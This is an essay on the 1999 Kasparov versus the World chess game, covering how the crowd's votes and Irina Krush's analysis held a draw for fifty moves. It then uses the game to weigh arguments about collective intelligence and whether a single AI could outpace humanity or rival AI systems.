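# Kasparov versus the World: can many weaker minds together match one strong mind?

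## The 1999 game and how the crowd held Kasparov for fifty moves

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a single game on the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Writers on collective intelligence, and more recently on AI, cite the game because it seems to test whether many weaker minds together can match one strong mind. The World Team played Black. The name here covers the voters, their advisers and the discussion around them. The team lost after 62 moves, but after fifty the position was still a draw with correct play.

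### Rules, advisers and voters

Microsoft ran the game on MSN, its network of internet services. Kasparov, who had White, and the World Team each had a day per move, according to Microsoft's *Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Challenges the World on MSN.com* (1999). Voters could choose a move suggested by an adviser or enter their own, and the move with the most votes won, even without a majority. In practice, people had 18 hours to vote, from 3 p.m. to 9 a.m. New York time (Krush and Regan, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, 1999). MSN also hosted a public forum where anyone could argue about the next move.

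Four young players advised the voters. Etienne Bacrot of France, 16, was already a grandmaster, the highest title in chess. Florin Felecan, 19, was the top-rated American under 21, Irina Krush, 15, was the US women's champion, and Elisabeth Pähtz, 14, was one of Germany's best juniors. Each published a recommended move with reasons. The grandmaster Danny King moderated and wrote a commentary, but did not officially endorse any move. Kasparov had apparently suggested using young players himself. He did not want a grudge match with a rival grandmaster, which would have been too much like his normal matches.

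Microsoft hoped that advisers and a slow pace, which gave voters time to talk, would prevent a repeat of an earlier farce. In August 1996 Anatoly Karpov, who held one of the two rival world titles, played against an internet vote. The voters had no advisers and only ten minutes for each move, and a computer played the most popular choice. About 250 people voted on a typical move, and they resigned after 32 moves and four and a half hours, as RFE/RL's *Russia* (1996) reported. Polhill's *Chess* (1996), a humorous newspaper column, suggested that on the fifth move the strong players split between two ambitious options, so a tame move won because the weaker players all chose it. Polhill gave no vote counts, so this is a guess, but under a plurality vote two good moves can take support from each other and let a worse one win.

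Microsoft (1999) counted more than 3 million visitors to the site over four months, which US Chess' *Kasparov vs. the World* misreports as "three million votes". Microsoft also counted more than 50,000 people who voted (a list in the same press release has 58,000). In *The Kasparov-World Match* (1999), Peter Marko, who edited digests of the forum for the World Team, and the computer-chess researcher Guy Haworth put the usual turnout at about 5,000 voters per move. They also thought that 90 to 95 percent of voters saw only the advisers' moves. That would leave perhaps 250 to 500 voters on a typical move who followed the forum, including a core of 10 to 20 who did the regular analysis.

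### The queen move on move ten

Chess notation gives the move number, a letter for the piece and the square where it lands, with three dots if the move is Black's. So 10...Qe6 is Black's tenth move, queen to e6. N stands for knight, and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move.

The first nine moves were fairly quiet. Kasparov apologised to the advisers by email for his third move, a bishop check that he called "unattractive". Krush and Regan suspected that he was saving his best preparation for a title match. Black usually castled on move ten, after which White had enjoyed a small, lasting edge in recent games between strong players.

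Krush had found a different move more than a week before the position arose. While studying the position on an old pocket chess set during a tournament in Philadelphia, she noticed that the queen could go to e6 and attack two White pawns at once. Nobody had played this in a recorded game. She showed it to her trainers, the grandmasters Giorgi Kacheishvili and Ron Henley, posted the idea on the forum, and emailed Pähtz to say that she would propose it. Pähtz recommended it too, but Bacrot and Felecan did not, and The Independent reported an even split among the advisers. The move won with 53% of the vote, a margin Krush remembered as narrow.

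*Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World* (Regan, 1999) explains that Krush lobbied Pähtz before learning that the organisers discouraged contact between advisers. After that, the four advisers worked separately.

The World's 10...Qe6 changed the character of the game, and Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess." He replied aggressively, sending a knight deep into Black's position, where it attacked king and rook together. Black gave up the rook, but Black's queen took the two pawns it had attacked, and Black then captured the trapped knight. This left White with a rook against a knight and two pawns, which is roughly an even trade, and Black's king in the middle of the board behind a wall of pawns. By move 16 Kasparov was saying in a Microsoft press release that the World had made no mistakes. Microsoft had reason to publish such praise, but the course of the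 game supports his assessment. On move 28 he could have taken a draw by repeating the position. Krush and Regan do not believe that White ever stood worse, but they judged that after Black's 29th move Black did not stand worse either.

### How Krush's side chose a move

None of the other advisers showed much interest in the forum. Krush read it, answered people and asked for more. She also got ideas from her trainers and, by email, from outsiders, above all Alexander Khalifman of the Grandmaster Chess School in St Petersburg, who won the world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation, while the game was being played.

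The proposals went into an analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves, replies and refutations, which anyone could read on the website of Krush's friends at SmartChess. Krush directed the work and volunteers maintained the files, often around the clock, according to *Kasparov Versus the World*, the second part of her article with Regan, though popular accounts have her keeping the record herself. People used the tree to avoid working through lines that someone else had already refuted, and to see where a promising move still had a flaw. Shortly before the deadline, Krush picked one of the moves that had not been refuted and published it with the supporting variations, so that voters could see the reasons for it.

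Move 15 shows how much the deadline mattered. Krush was considering 15...Rd8, but one reply by White still had no answer, so she recommended a different rook move, 15...Ra8, an idea from the British grandmaster Jonathan Speelman. The answer to White's reply came after the deadline. A move later, an email from Khalifman correcting one of her assessments turned her towards 16...Ne4.

The best example is move 18. Kasparov's queen had just attacked two pawns, and Black could not comfortably keep both. Krush had planned 18...Nd4, a counterattack with the knight. She analysed it to an ending that Black could perhaps survive, but thought the World Team could aim higher. Khalifman suggested 18...f5, which moves the more valuable pawn out of danger and lets White take the other. The SmartChess analysts spent days looking for flaws in it. Once the recommendation was ready, Khalifman wrote again, alarmed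 that the bishop move 19.Bg5 was stronger than he had thought. Krush replied with a possible defence, 19...Qd4.

Kasparov did play 19.Bg5. By then the analysts had found a rook capture they had overlooked, six moves deep in Krush's defence, so they dropped that defence and turned to 19...Qb4. Krush and Regan later suspected that the discarded move might have been playable. The tree was good at exposing errors, but analysts could also reject a sound move when nobody found the repair in time.

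Chess engines, programs that search for good moves, helped too. A group of voters who called themselves the Computer Chess Team divided positions among their machines, and the World Team's preparation for move 30 included a fine pawn move that Krush and Regan credit to computers. Kasparov seems to have believed that a large group of grandmasters was secretly helping the World Team. Krush answered that in some respects "'Irina Krush' was a pseudonym for the World Team Bulletin Boards." The strongest regular analysts on those boards were Regan and Antti Pihlajasalo of Finland, both International Masters, one title below grandmaster.

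### The votes

Krush's recommendation won every vote from move 10 to move 50. The shares make this look less secure than it sounds.

| Move played | Share | Runner-up | The other three advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15...Ra8 | 48% | 15...b5, 15% | three different moves |
| 16...Ne4 | 50% | 16...Nd4, 14% | three different moves |
| 18...f5 | 43% | 18...Nd4, 35% | all for 18...Nd4 |
| 26...f4 | 42.61% | 26...Bc5, 42.14% | all for 26...Bc5 |
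| 36...Kd5 | 37.69% | 36...b2, 37.11% | Bacrot and Felecan for 36...b2, Pähtz for 36...Nb4 |

In these five votes, Krush's side drew between 38% and 50%. The split among the opposing votes varied far more, and the runner-up came close only when the other advisers agreed with each other. So Krush usually led the largest minority, and the plurality rule that may have hurt Karpov's opponents worked in her favour. It is hard to say how much of her support came from the arguments and how much from a habit of following her after move 10. The fame of a chess institution did not decide the vote, since the St Petersburg school had also backed 15...b5, which got 15%.

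Some people voted carelessly. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. On move 46, 9% voted to promote a pawn to a queen at once, a losing move that all the advisers opposed, and on the next move 15% voted for a losing knight retreat. A good move can still win a plurality if the careless voters are few or do not all choose the same bad move.

26...f4 won the vote by less than half a percentage point, or about two dozen votes if turnout was near the usual 5,000. The idea came from a forum user called Yasha (Yaaqov Vaingorten). The pawn blocks the route by which Kasparov's bishop could return to challenge Black's best piece. Forum analysts refined the idea, and Krush asked Henley to examine the variations that worried her. He found answers overnight, and she doubted that she would have recommended the move so confidently without them. Commentators disagree about how much the choice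 mattered. US Chess gave a line in which the rival move, 26...Bc5, also draws, while Regan thought that 26...Bc5 ran into trouble after a quiet queen move, and that a third option might have been better than either.

### The pawn race

The two sides traded queens on move 31. Kasparov then had pawns advancing up the right side of the board, and the World Team had one advancing down the left. Each side was racing to get a pawn to the far end, where it would become a queen, and in such a race one wasted move can decide the game.

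On move 35 Kasparov put his king in the corner, away from the action, with 35.Kh1. He did this to leave the neighbouring square free for his rook and to avoid a knight check that Black needed in several lines. The World Team's preparation covered the move in only one paragraph, which Regan had emailed to Henley the day before. It gave a short proof that after two more natural moves the obvious pawn advance, 36...b2, would lose by force. Krush saw Kasparov's move before the public did, but the rules forbade her to tell the forum. She worked through the night with Henley and two SmartChess analysts.

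Her system was breaking down at about the same time. Forum users had been insulting her since around move 10 and accusing her of stealing ideas. She stopped reading the forum, and the volunteers who kept the analysis files quit over similar abuse. A petition that John O'Connell, a team member, organised on a separate website helped bring her back after a couple of days, and SmartChess staff helped her restore the files. From then on she ignored most posters. By move 40 she was reading about 20 people, and by move 50 fewer than a dozen, besides her private correspondents. The World Team was nominally as large as ever, but far fewer people were contributing ideas to its decisions.

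On move 36, Krush recommended 36...Kd5, a king move. Two advisers recommended the pawn advance that Regan had refuted, and the third chose a knight move that *Kasparov Versus the World* also shows to be losing. The king move won by 0.58 percentage points, roughly 29 votes in 5,000. If fifteen of its voters had switched to the runner-up, the World would have lost the game. Marko and Haworth, who were sympathetic to the team, credited its survival to care, growing energy and "several slices of luck."

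On move 37 the team again chose the right pawn move, 37...e6, over a popular one that loses. Kasparov had overlooked how well 37...e6 defended. At a press conference in London on 2 September he said that the World Team was playing far better than he would expect from anyone below grandmaster strength, according to Microsoft's *Garry Kasparov Calls MSN World Challenge "One for the History Books"* (1999). The team was probably lucky again when he passed over the rook move 38.Rd1, which the forum had feared for some time. Krush and Regan gave it as a draw, but a later and longer analysis apparently found a win for White against the reply they had planned.

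Kasparov instead played a sequence in which both sides had little choice. Meanwhile, the organisers, who had not expected such a long game, considered speeding it up by having the sides exchange strings of conditional moves. Krush said she would withdraw if they did, arguing that the World Team needed time to coordinate and agree on each move.

On move 50 both sides promoted a pawn. Kasparov then had a king, a queen and a pawn three squares from promotion, against the World's king, queen and two pawns, which were much further from promoting. Endgame tablebases, which list the result of every position with a small set of pieces under perfect play, now confirm that this is a draw. In 1999 there were no tablebases for seven pieces, and chess engines gave little guidance. Before the ending arrived, Regan had written a plain guide for all voters, *World Team Game Strategy From Move 51 On*. Black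 had to keep checking White's king so that White's pawn had no time to advance. Losing a pawn would often help Black, because its own pawns got in the way of the checks.

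## How the World Team lost, and what the game measured

The World Team still had a drawn position for three more moves after move 50, but its members no longer agreed on how to play. Kasparov's 51.Qh7 put his queen behind his king on the diagonal leading to Black's king, so moving his king could uncover a check. Krush recommended 51...Ka1, which moves Black's king off the diagonal. Forum analysts had worked on that move through September and concluded that it drew, and she had considered attaching a draw offer to it. Pähtz proposed 51...b5, Felecan proposed 51...d5, and Bacrot sent no recommendation. 51...b5 won the vote by 39% to 34%, although no adviser had published much analysis of it.

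Bean, an Australian team member, wrote in *Chess Dispute* just before the game ended that Krush had not lost a vote since move 6. US Chess blamed a late posting by Krush. Regan corrected this in *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World*, writing that until move 58 Krush was the only adviser who was always on time.

A forum user called Jose Unodos claimed to have swung the vote on move 51 by voting repeatedly under different email addresses. Microsoft replied that this was impossible. Two moves later Martin Sims, a team member from New Zealand, cast about 250 votes for 53...Qe2, which gives the queen away for nothing, and the move reached the published top five with nearly 5%. Those figures imply a turnout of a little over 5,000, while Microsoft was claiming 6,000 to 10,000, according to Salon's *Microsoft chess* (1999). So one person could have produced most or all of the winning margin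 on move 51. Nobody has shown that Unodos did, and Microsoft said after the game that ballot stuffing had mattered only on move 59.

On move 52 the forum found a good move but lost the vote. In about 36 hours Carter Mobley, who posted as "Alekhine via Ouija", and several others built a detailed case for 52...Kc1, while Krush was travelling back from a tournament in Armenia. But Felecan and Pähtz recommended 52...Kb2. King, usually neutral, argued against 52...Kc1, and the St Petersburg school's website still showed an older recommendation. 52...Kb2 won with 42% of the vote. In *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame*, Krush, Regan and Hodges argue that Kasparov had an advantage here because the World Team had to find the best move and then win a vote for it: "Two different problems that must be solved every two days!"

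### Move 54

Kasparov then moved his queen to f4, and the four advisers split three ways. Krush wanted 54...b4, which gives up a pawn so that Black's queen can start checking. Felecan and Pähtz proposed 54...Qd3, and Bacrot proposed 54...Qd5. Either queen move would have drawn, but the World Team played 54...b4, which loses.

*Move 54*, by Krush, Regan and Hodges, explains how this happened. The analysts had been most afraid of a different queen move, 54.Qf2, and had spent their time on it. They had found that 54...Qd5 lost quickly against it, and they were nervous about 54...Qd3. When Kasparov played 54.Qf4 instead, they checked that the quick win they knew against 54...b4 no longer worked, but they did not examine 54...Qd5 in depth. Krush had a gut feeling that neither queen move gave Black more than a 30% chance. In December, while writing up the game, the three still thought that forum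 posts with titles like "Another Qd5 loss" had been about the position on the board, when the posts were about 54.Qf2. They compared the mistake to what Nikolaus Krogius, who wrote on the psychology of chess blunders, called a "retained image", in which a player goes on seeing an earlier position after it has changed.

The pawn sacrifice came from the analysis of 52...Kc1. It works with Black's king on c1 but loses with the king on a1, where it now stood, and nobody appreciated the difference at the time. So the lost vote on move 52 did some damage after all, because the idea the team had prepared no longer worked.

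Bacrot may have picked 54...Qd5 on general grounds, since it puts the queen in the centre, but he had published no variations to support it, so voters had little reason to prefer it. For months they had done well by trusting the adviser who published her analysis, but this time her recommendation was wrong, even though it was the best supported.

After 54...b4 White could force checkmate, though according to Marko and Haworth it would have taken until move 137 against the best defence. On each of moves 56, 57 and 58 Kasparov had exactly one winning move, and he played it every time.

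### The late email and the thrown queen

Kasparov's 58th move reached Krush after 1 a.m. New York time, after she had gone to bed ahead of a day of school tests. SmartChess warned Microsoft that her recommendation would be late. She sent it at 3:20 p.m., twenty minutes after voting opened, and again at 8:10 p.m. Microsoft said the email arrived after 7 p.m., when it generally had nobody on duty to update the site. Throughout the vote, the page carried a notice that her recommendation would "appear here shortly".

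Krush favored 58...Qf5. The forum had already worked out that 58...Qe4 lost by force, but Bacrot and Pähtz recommended it, King called it a "sensible option", and it won the vote by 49% to 44%. Bean argued that an explicit warning from Krush would have reversed the result, which is plausible given the small gap. 58...Qf5 would not have saved the game, because it also loses with perfect play, but it would have been a much harder test for Kasparov. Marko and Haworth estimated that he would have had to work through about 15 moves before his chess engine, Deep Junior, could detect a won ending.

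The forum's members were furious, and the site gave them no way to resign. They organised a vote for 59...Qe1, another move that gives away the queen, and it got 66.27% of the vote. Microsoft cited ballot stuffing, deleted every vote for the move and played 59...Kb2. Salon quoted a Microsoft spokeswoman as saying, "You live by the Internet, you die by the Internet." Some people certainly voted more than once, but Bean objected that many others had voted exactly once, for a legal move. Microsoft did not explain how it had detected stuffing this time but not before.

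Krush made no more recommendations, because she thought that continuing to advise in a lost position would insult Kasparov and her teammates. Microsoft added a resign button, which 28% of voters chose at first. With his 62nd move, Kasparov announced a forced mate that the chess program Deep Junior had found, and 51% then voted to resign.

### What the tablebases settled

Programmers compute an endgame tablebase backwards from every possible checkmate, so its results do not depend on anyone's judgement. The standard tables of October 1999 covered at most five pieces, and this ending had seven. Some team members looked up the position without Black's two pawns, found a draw and were encouraged. This was a poor guide, because some positions in the ending are draws with both black pawns, losses for Black with only one, and draws again with neither.

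Peter Karrer, a Swiss member of the team, filled part of the gap after the game. He built tables for the six-piece positions that arise once White has captured one of the pawns. The files were too large to send over the internet of the time, so they went by post from Switzerland to Alabama on CDs. The tables covered the game from Kasparov's capture on move 55 onwards. For earlier moves, the analysts still had to work by hand, using Karrer's tables wherever a line ended in a capture. Full seven-piece tables, known as the Lomonosov tablebases, have existed since 2012.

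| Move | Played | Krush's choice | Result of the played move with perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51...b5, 39% | 51...Ka1, 34% | Draw |
| 52 | 52...Kb2, 42% | 52...Kc1 | Draw |
| 54 | 54...b4 | 54...b4 | Loss |
| 58 | 58...Qe4, 49% | 58...Qf5, 44% | Loss, as with 58...Qf5 |

The voters overruled Krush three times in this ending, but none of those votes changed the theoretical result. They lost the game by voting for a move she recommended. This does not fit the popular story that fraud on move 51 or Microsoft's email on move 58 deprived the World of a draw.

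The tables also showed that nearly everyone who had analysed the ending had made mistakes. Kasparov and the Israeli grandmaster Boris Alterman published a supposed winning line against 58...Qf5. Regan found a flaw in it and announced that 58...Qf5 drew. On 20 November 1999 Karrer's computation confirmed the flaw, but then found two other wins that both sides had missed. Krush and colleagues later claimed that 52...Kb2 had been a losing move, and Regan set out one of the supposed wins in *53. Qe4! Would Have Won More Quickly for Kasparov*. The seven-piece tables contradict this. Regan had already withdrawn a related claim, that 54...Qd3 loses, in an update to *Kasparov Versus the World*, after another team member pointed out an overlooked queen check. He called it "a simple oversight, seeing only 63 squares". Since strong players with months to spare and partial tables could not get this ending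 right, a single grandmaster could easily have made the error on move 54, and it is little evidence of a weakness particular to crowds.

### One mind against many?

Neither side was quite what the title of the match suggests. Kasparov took advice at times from his trainer Yury Dokhoian and from Alterman, and he had the chess program Deep Junior. He also read the World Team's forum, where the team published its plans, worries and refutations. In an online chat five days after the game, he said, "Of course I used it to my advantage". He also had the white pieces, which give a small edge.

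The World Team had help from engines and grandmasters too, including Khalifman. It also benefited from the slow pace, which narrows the gap between a great player and a good one. Everybody could look up openings and try out moves on a board, whereas in an ordinary game Kasparov's ability to calculate in his head would have counted for far more. Nobody can work out how far the two sides' advantages offset each other.

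One good game is also weak evidence that the World Team was stronger than its strongest member. Khalifman was rated perhaps 150 to 250 points below Kasparov. Under the chess rating formula, a player that far behind is expected to score between about a fifth and a third of the points, many of them from draws. So a grandmaster of Khalifman's strength, playing alone, would sometimes have held Kasparov for 53 moves too.

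Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about collective intelligence, thinks the World Team ended up stronger than any individual in it, and arguably stronger than any player in history apart from Kasparov at his peak. He attributes this to coordination. Krush was a weaker player than several of her advisers, but she knew what all of them thought, so she could choose better than stronger players who saw only their own analysis. Nielsen takes the game as convincing evidence that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond the ability of any member.

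The rival reading is that Kasparov was really playing Krush and a few friends, and that everyone else only voted. Kasparov leaned toward this view. During the game he hinted that his real opponent was the St Petersburg school, and later he said it was SmartChess. The voting record partly supports him, since by Bean's count the World played Krush's recommendation on 53 of the first 57 moves. Krush rejected the idea and stressed how much she had drawn from other people.

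She has the stronger case about where the moves came from. The ideas that Krush and Regan credit to Speelman, Khalifman and the forum user Vaingorten came from outside Krush's circle. Marko and Haworth also thought unofficial analysts had saved the team from an early defeat several times before move 40. Krush could not have picked a circle in June that included all of these people.

But this supports a narrower claim than Nielsen's. The open forum let a few dozen useful people find the game and Krush, but it did not turn the other 50,000 participants into analysts. The game also can't settle whether the group played better than its best member, because nobody had Khalifman, or Krush and her two trainers, play Kasparov at the same pace with the same engines and no forum.

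### What voting alone could do

There is a well-known argument that the voters might have mattered more than this. Voting is one form of aggregation, the general name for any procedure that turns many people's judgements into one decision. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between two options, one of them right. Each voter is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is then

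$$P=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If *p* is above one half, the majority's chance of being right climbs towards certainty as the number of voters grows. If 5,001 people vote, about the usual turnout, and each is right 51% of the time, then on average 2,551 vote correctly, and 2,501 are enough for a majority. That margin of 50 votes is larger than the typical random swing (the standard deviation) of about 35, so the majority is right about 92% of the time.

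If each voter is right 49% of the time, the majority is right about 8% of the time, by the same arithmetic. In difficult chess positions, voters tend to be right less than half the time, because the natural move is often wrong. The pawn advance that nearly won the vote on move 36 was one such move. A single mistake can also lose the game. Even if the majority were right 92% of the time, a team facing ten critical decisions would get all ten right only about 44% of the time.

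The World Team also failed to meet the theorem's other condition, that voters be independent, since nearly all of its voters saw only the advisers' moves. If more than half of the voters copy one adviser, the majority is right exactly when that adviser is right, whether 50 people vote or 50,000. Far fewer copiers are enough if the other voters are each right only about half the time. If 500 of the 5,001 voters follow one adviser and the others are each right 51% of the time, the 500 decide practically every vote, because the margin among the others is almost never large enough to outweigh them.

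Copying is sensible when the adviser is much better than the voters, as Krush was. Copying an adviser who is right 95% of the time beats the independent crowd's 92%, but copying one who is right 80% of the time does worse. Either way, the voters no longer catch the adviser's mistakes. The analysts behind Krush could have caught her mistake on move 54, but by then they were not independent of each other, because they had been reading the same files and worrying about the same queen move.

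Counting the advisers equally would have been better on move 54, when two of the four backed 54...Qd3, which draws. But on move 36 two of the four wanted the losing pawn advance, and under the same rule the World would have had a lost position eighteen moves earlier.

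## The game as evidence about superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has used Kasparov's win to argue that an AI could outdo human civilisation with far less brainpower than all humans combined. The argument is part of a longer dispute about how suddenly AI might overtake people.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that beat every human at such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and people often call a very fast one "foom". In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it in a long series of blog posts. Hanson expected something much less abrupt.

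Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compares an AI improving itself to a chain reaction in a pile of uranium. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split more atoms, and the outcome depends on *k*, the average number of new splits each split causes. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is slightly above one, the reaction grows slowly enough for people to manage, and if it is well above one, the pile explodes. For AI, *k* is how much new thinking ability a system gains by investing its present ability in improving itself. Yudkowsky expects one project to reach a *k* well above one and leave its rivals behind before they can react. He takes Hanson's view to be roughly the middle case, in which AI speeds up economic growth but no single system matters much next to an economy of seven billion people.

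The two also debated in person in 2011, and Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) sets out what he thinks they really disagree about. One team could get far ahead of the others only if there are large undiscovered insights into how to build a thinking system, each so powerful that the team that finds it will also find the next one before everybody else. Hanson doubts that there are many such insights. He argues that most of the value in innovation comes from large numbers of small improvements, and that future AIs will owe most of their ability to accumulated knowledge and computing power.

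Yudkowsky and Hanson have the same disagreement about why humans left chimpanzees behind. Yudkowsky thinks the cause was better brains, while Hanson thinks it was culture, since language let people pass on what they had learned. So Hanson thinks the great human advantage was combining what many minds know, which Yudkowsky thinks people do badly.

### From one chess game to human civilisation

Yudkowsky uses the game to consider how capable everyone else would be together if an AI had to compete with them all. A human brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move, so the World Team had about 5 × 10^17 synapses, which Yudkowsky rounds up to 10^18. The team still lost to Kasparov, who had about 10^14.

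He gives two reasons why so much combined brainpower achieved so little. First, people cannot copy skills. If the World Team had been made up of AIs, the best player could have copied its chess ability to all the others, whereas humans have to train each new expert from scratch, and nobody knows how to train another Kasparov. Second, people cannot copy a state of mind. An analyst who had thought hard about a position could not hand that understanding to a hundred others, have each explore a slightly different variation, and then merge the results, because they could only communicate by talking. Computer processors have a similar problem when the connection between them is slow, and waste work rebuilding what another processor already has.

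Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in science. The number of scientists grew enormously during the twentieth century, yet he doubts that progress was much faster from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970. An extra decade seems to help science far more than extra people do. (This makes his disagreement with Hanson about culture smaller than it looks, because people might combine their knowledge well across generations and badly within one.) Perhaps the problems are getting harder, or discoveries have to come one after another. Either limit would also apply to a large number of AIs. Yudkowsky thinks human institutions are more likely at fault, though he admits he is judging most fields from a great distance.

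Yudkowsky then argues that humanity's total computing power overstates what an AI would have to match. Seven billion people, each with 10^11 neurons and a thousand times as many synapses firing about 100 times a second, perform roughly 10^26 operations a second. But most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, do paperwork, and spend years learning what others already know. Each brain also uses its computing power inefficiently. By the same arithmetic, a single brain performs 10^16 operations a second, yet the chess engine Deep Rybka 3 was far stronger than Kasparov on 2.8 billion, over three million times fewer. After all these deductions, Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to compete with humanity on the problems that matter, though he gives no figure.

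The Rybka comparison is the weakest step. People have written extremely efficient programs for chess, and the computation saved there is little evidence of how much could be saved in, for example, biology. Yudkowsky himself points out that Kasparov held his own against the IBM computer Deep Blue while considering a tiny fraction of the moves it searched, so brains are not always so inefficient.

### Does counting synapses measure anything?

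Yudkowsky agrees with Nielsen that the World Team played far above the level of its best members in the 1999 game, and he accepts that many voters were too weak to contribute much. In a footnote added later, he says he has learned that Kasparov was reading the team's forum, and that this weakens the evidence "substantially". Four years later he used the game again in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute where he works, but left out the caveat. He concluded there that beating a thousand human brains does not take a thousand times the processing power of one.

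The 5,000-to-1 ratio is hard to defend. Perhaps a few dozen people supplied the World Team's ideas, and Kasparov had at least two helpers. The ratio of people analysing the game was therefore nearer ten to one, and everyone else mostly read a recommendation and voted for it.

Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that if the estimate is unfair, it may be unfair in a way that is typical of humanity's attempts to scale, since most people don't work on the hard problems of science either. That is a reasonable defence of his general conclusion, but it gives less support to his explanation that the loss came from the slowness of speech. If nearly all the voters were idle, their idleness accounts for most of the lost brainpower, and the game gives little idea how much was lost because speech is slow. Anyone who attributes the whole 5,000-to-1 loss to talking, and then also subtracts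 everyone who isn't a scientist from the 10^26, is subtracting the idle people twice.

The forum also complicates the use of this game as evidence about superintelligence. Kasparov could benefit from the team's analysis just by reading it, so written language conveyed quite a lot of what the analysts knew.

The confusion over forum posts about 54...Qd5 supports Yudkowsky's view. A team that could copy a whole line of thought, rather than just the title of a post, would probably have avoided it, although players thinking alone make the same kind of mistake.

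The result matters less to the argument than one might expect. If the World Team had found a drawing move on move 54 and held on, 5,000 people would only have matched one, which is still very poor scaling. Chess is also a poor way to measure how much stronger one side is. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If they are right, even a perfect player with the black pieces could have won only if Kasparov made a mistake.

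When the report came out in 2013, several readers discussed the chess example. One suggested a better test, in which teams of two, three and four players with known ratings would play many games against individuals and each other to work out a rating for each team. Another expected a team's strength to grow almost in proportion to its size up to five people, with very poor returns from a hundred upwards. A different objection was that a player who joins a team of 5,000 mostly looks at the same moves as everyone else, rather than at moves nobody has considered. Krush's analysis tree was partly meant to prevent this duplication, but it could only help the people who read it.

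### One AI or many?

Even if Yudkowsky is right about speech and copying, it doesn't follow that the winner will be a single AI. His improved World Team, in which players copy skills from each other, is a crowd of AIs. In the 2013 report he deliberately uses the word "agency" to include well-coordinated groups, and in 2017 he wrote that it matters little whether a system is a hundred agents or one, as long as its outward behavior is coherent.

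Hanson could therefore accept everything Yudkowsky says about the game. He explicitly set aside the advantages that AIs get from running on silicon, because every competing team would have them. The game is evidence about whether people can keep up with machines, but it is hardly any evidence about whether one machine can get far ahead of the others.

Yudkowsky's second conclusion depends on skills copying easily within a project but poorly between projects. He describes such a world, where the leading AIs are built too differently to share improvements, their makers keep secrets, and a seven-day lead grows until nobody can close it. He also describes the opposite world, where AIs are similar enough to trade improvements and selling a discovery earns more than hiding it. In that world, a very large AI may even split into pieces with their own goals because its internal connections are too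 slow, a problem the World Team also had.

Yudkowsky leans towards the first world, mainly because he expects the gains from self-improvement to outweigh everything else. But chess programs with openly published code had improved faster because programmers shared their ideas, and he wrote that this, together with Hanson's arguments, had moved him significantly towards taking the second world seriously.

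More recently, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, it could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even without a self-improvement loop. Their argument doesn't require one system to be ahead of the rest, since many AI systems doing research at once would be enough.

Yudkowsky returned to chess and teamwork in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a parable that does not mention the 1999 game. A mediocre club player, Mr. Humman, loses to a visiting International Master and proposes that they play as a team, so that each can cover the other's weaknesses. The master declines because explaining a question to Humman would take longer than answering it himself, and he would have to check Humman's answer anyway. Another character contrasts this with an AI that could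 split into a thousand "mutually telepathic" copies.

This is a fair account of a fast game between players of very different strength, but it fits the 1999 game less well. Regan was a weaker player than Henley, but his email about the pawn advance on move 36 helped to save the game. He had looked at a line that Henley hadn't, and with a day for each move he had time to explain it. Today's AI agents can copy skills perfectly, but instead of using telepathy they mostly send each other text, so their conversations are not so different from a forum's.

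### Are corporations already superintelligent?

The economist Glen Weyl says in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence is "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which can do things no individual can. If he is right, centuries of experience governing institutions might help us govern AI.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had already answered a version of this claim about corporations. He grants that a company such as SpaceX designs better rockets than any one engineer could. It divides the work among specialists, which gives it an unusually broad range of abilities without making it better than the best specialist at any one of them. Some tasks are harder to divide. A company that had to win at the strategy game StarCraft, at which people still beat AI when he made the video, would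 hire the best player available and play at that player's level. Several fairly good players sharing control of one army would lose to a single very good one. Miles called Kasparov against the World the classic example of this.

The game is not a very good example of many weaker minds failing to match a strong one, since a team of weaker players held Kasparov to a drawn position for 53 moves. The slow pace did help them. The game fits well enough with Miles's more careful claim that on some tasks groups cannot combine their intelligence into *highly* superhuman performance.

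What a group can do on such tasks is collect many suggestions and keep the best one, which is called best-of-*n* selection. Miles modelled it by giving each person's idea a quality drawn from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. He then simulated groups of different sizes a hundred million times. One can also calculate the answer directly. For *n* independent ideas with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected quality of the best is

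$$E_n=\mu+\sigma m_n,\qquad m_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here *φ* is the standard bell curve and *Φ*(*x*) is the share of its area to the left of *x*. The factor *m_n* is the number of standard deviations by which the best idea beats the average one. It is 0.56 for two people, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

| Number of ideas | Expected best, standard deviation 20 | Figures Miles gave | Expected best, standard deviation 10 |
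|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | about 107 | 106 |
| 100 | 150 | about 125 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | about 135 | 132 |

Miles's figures fit a standard deviation closer to 10, not the one he stated, so he probably simulated something slightly different from what he described. With his stated numbers, groups do considerably better than he said, but the returns still diminish quickly. By the same formula, 5,000 people reach about 174, 50,000 reach about 185, and seven billion, a case Miles left to his viewers, reach about 228.

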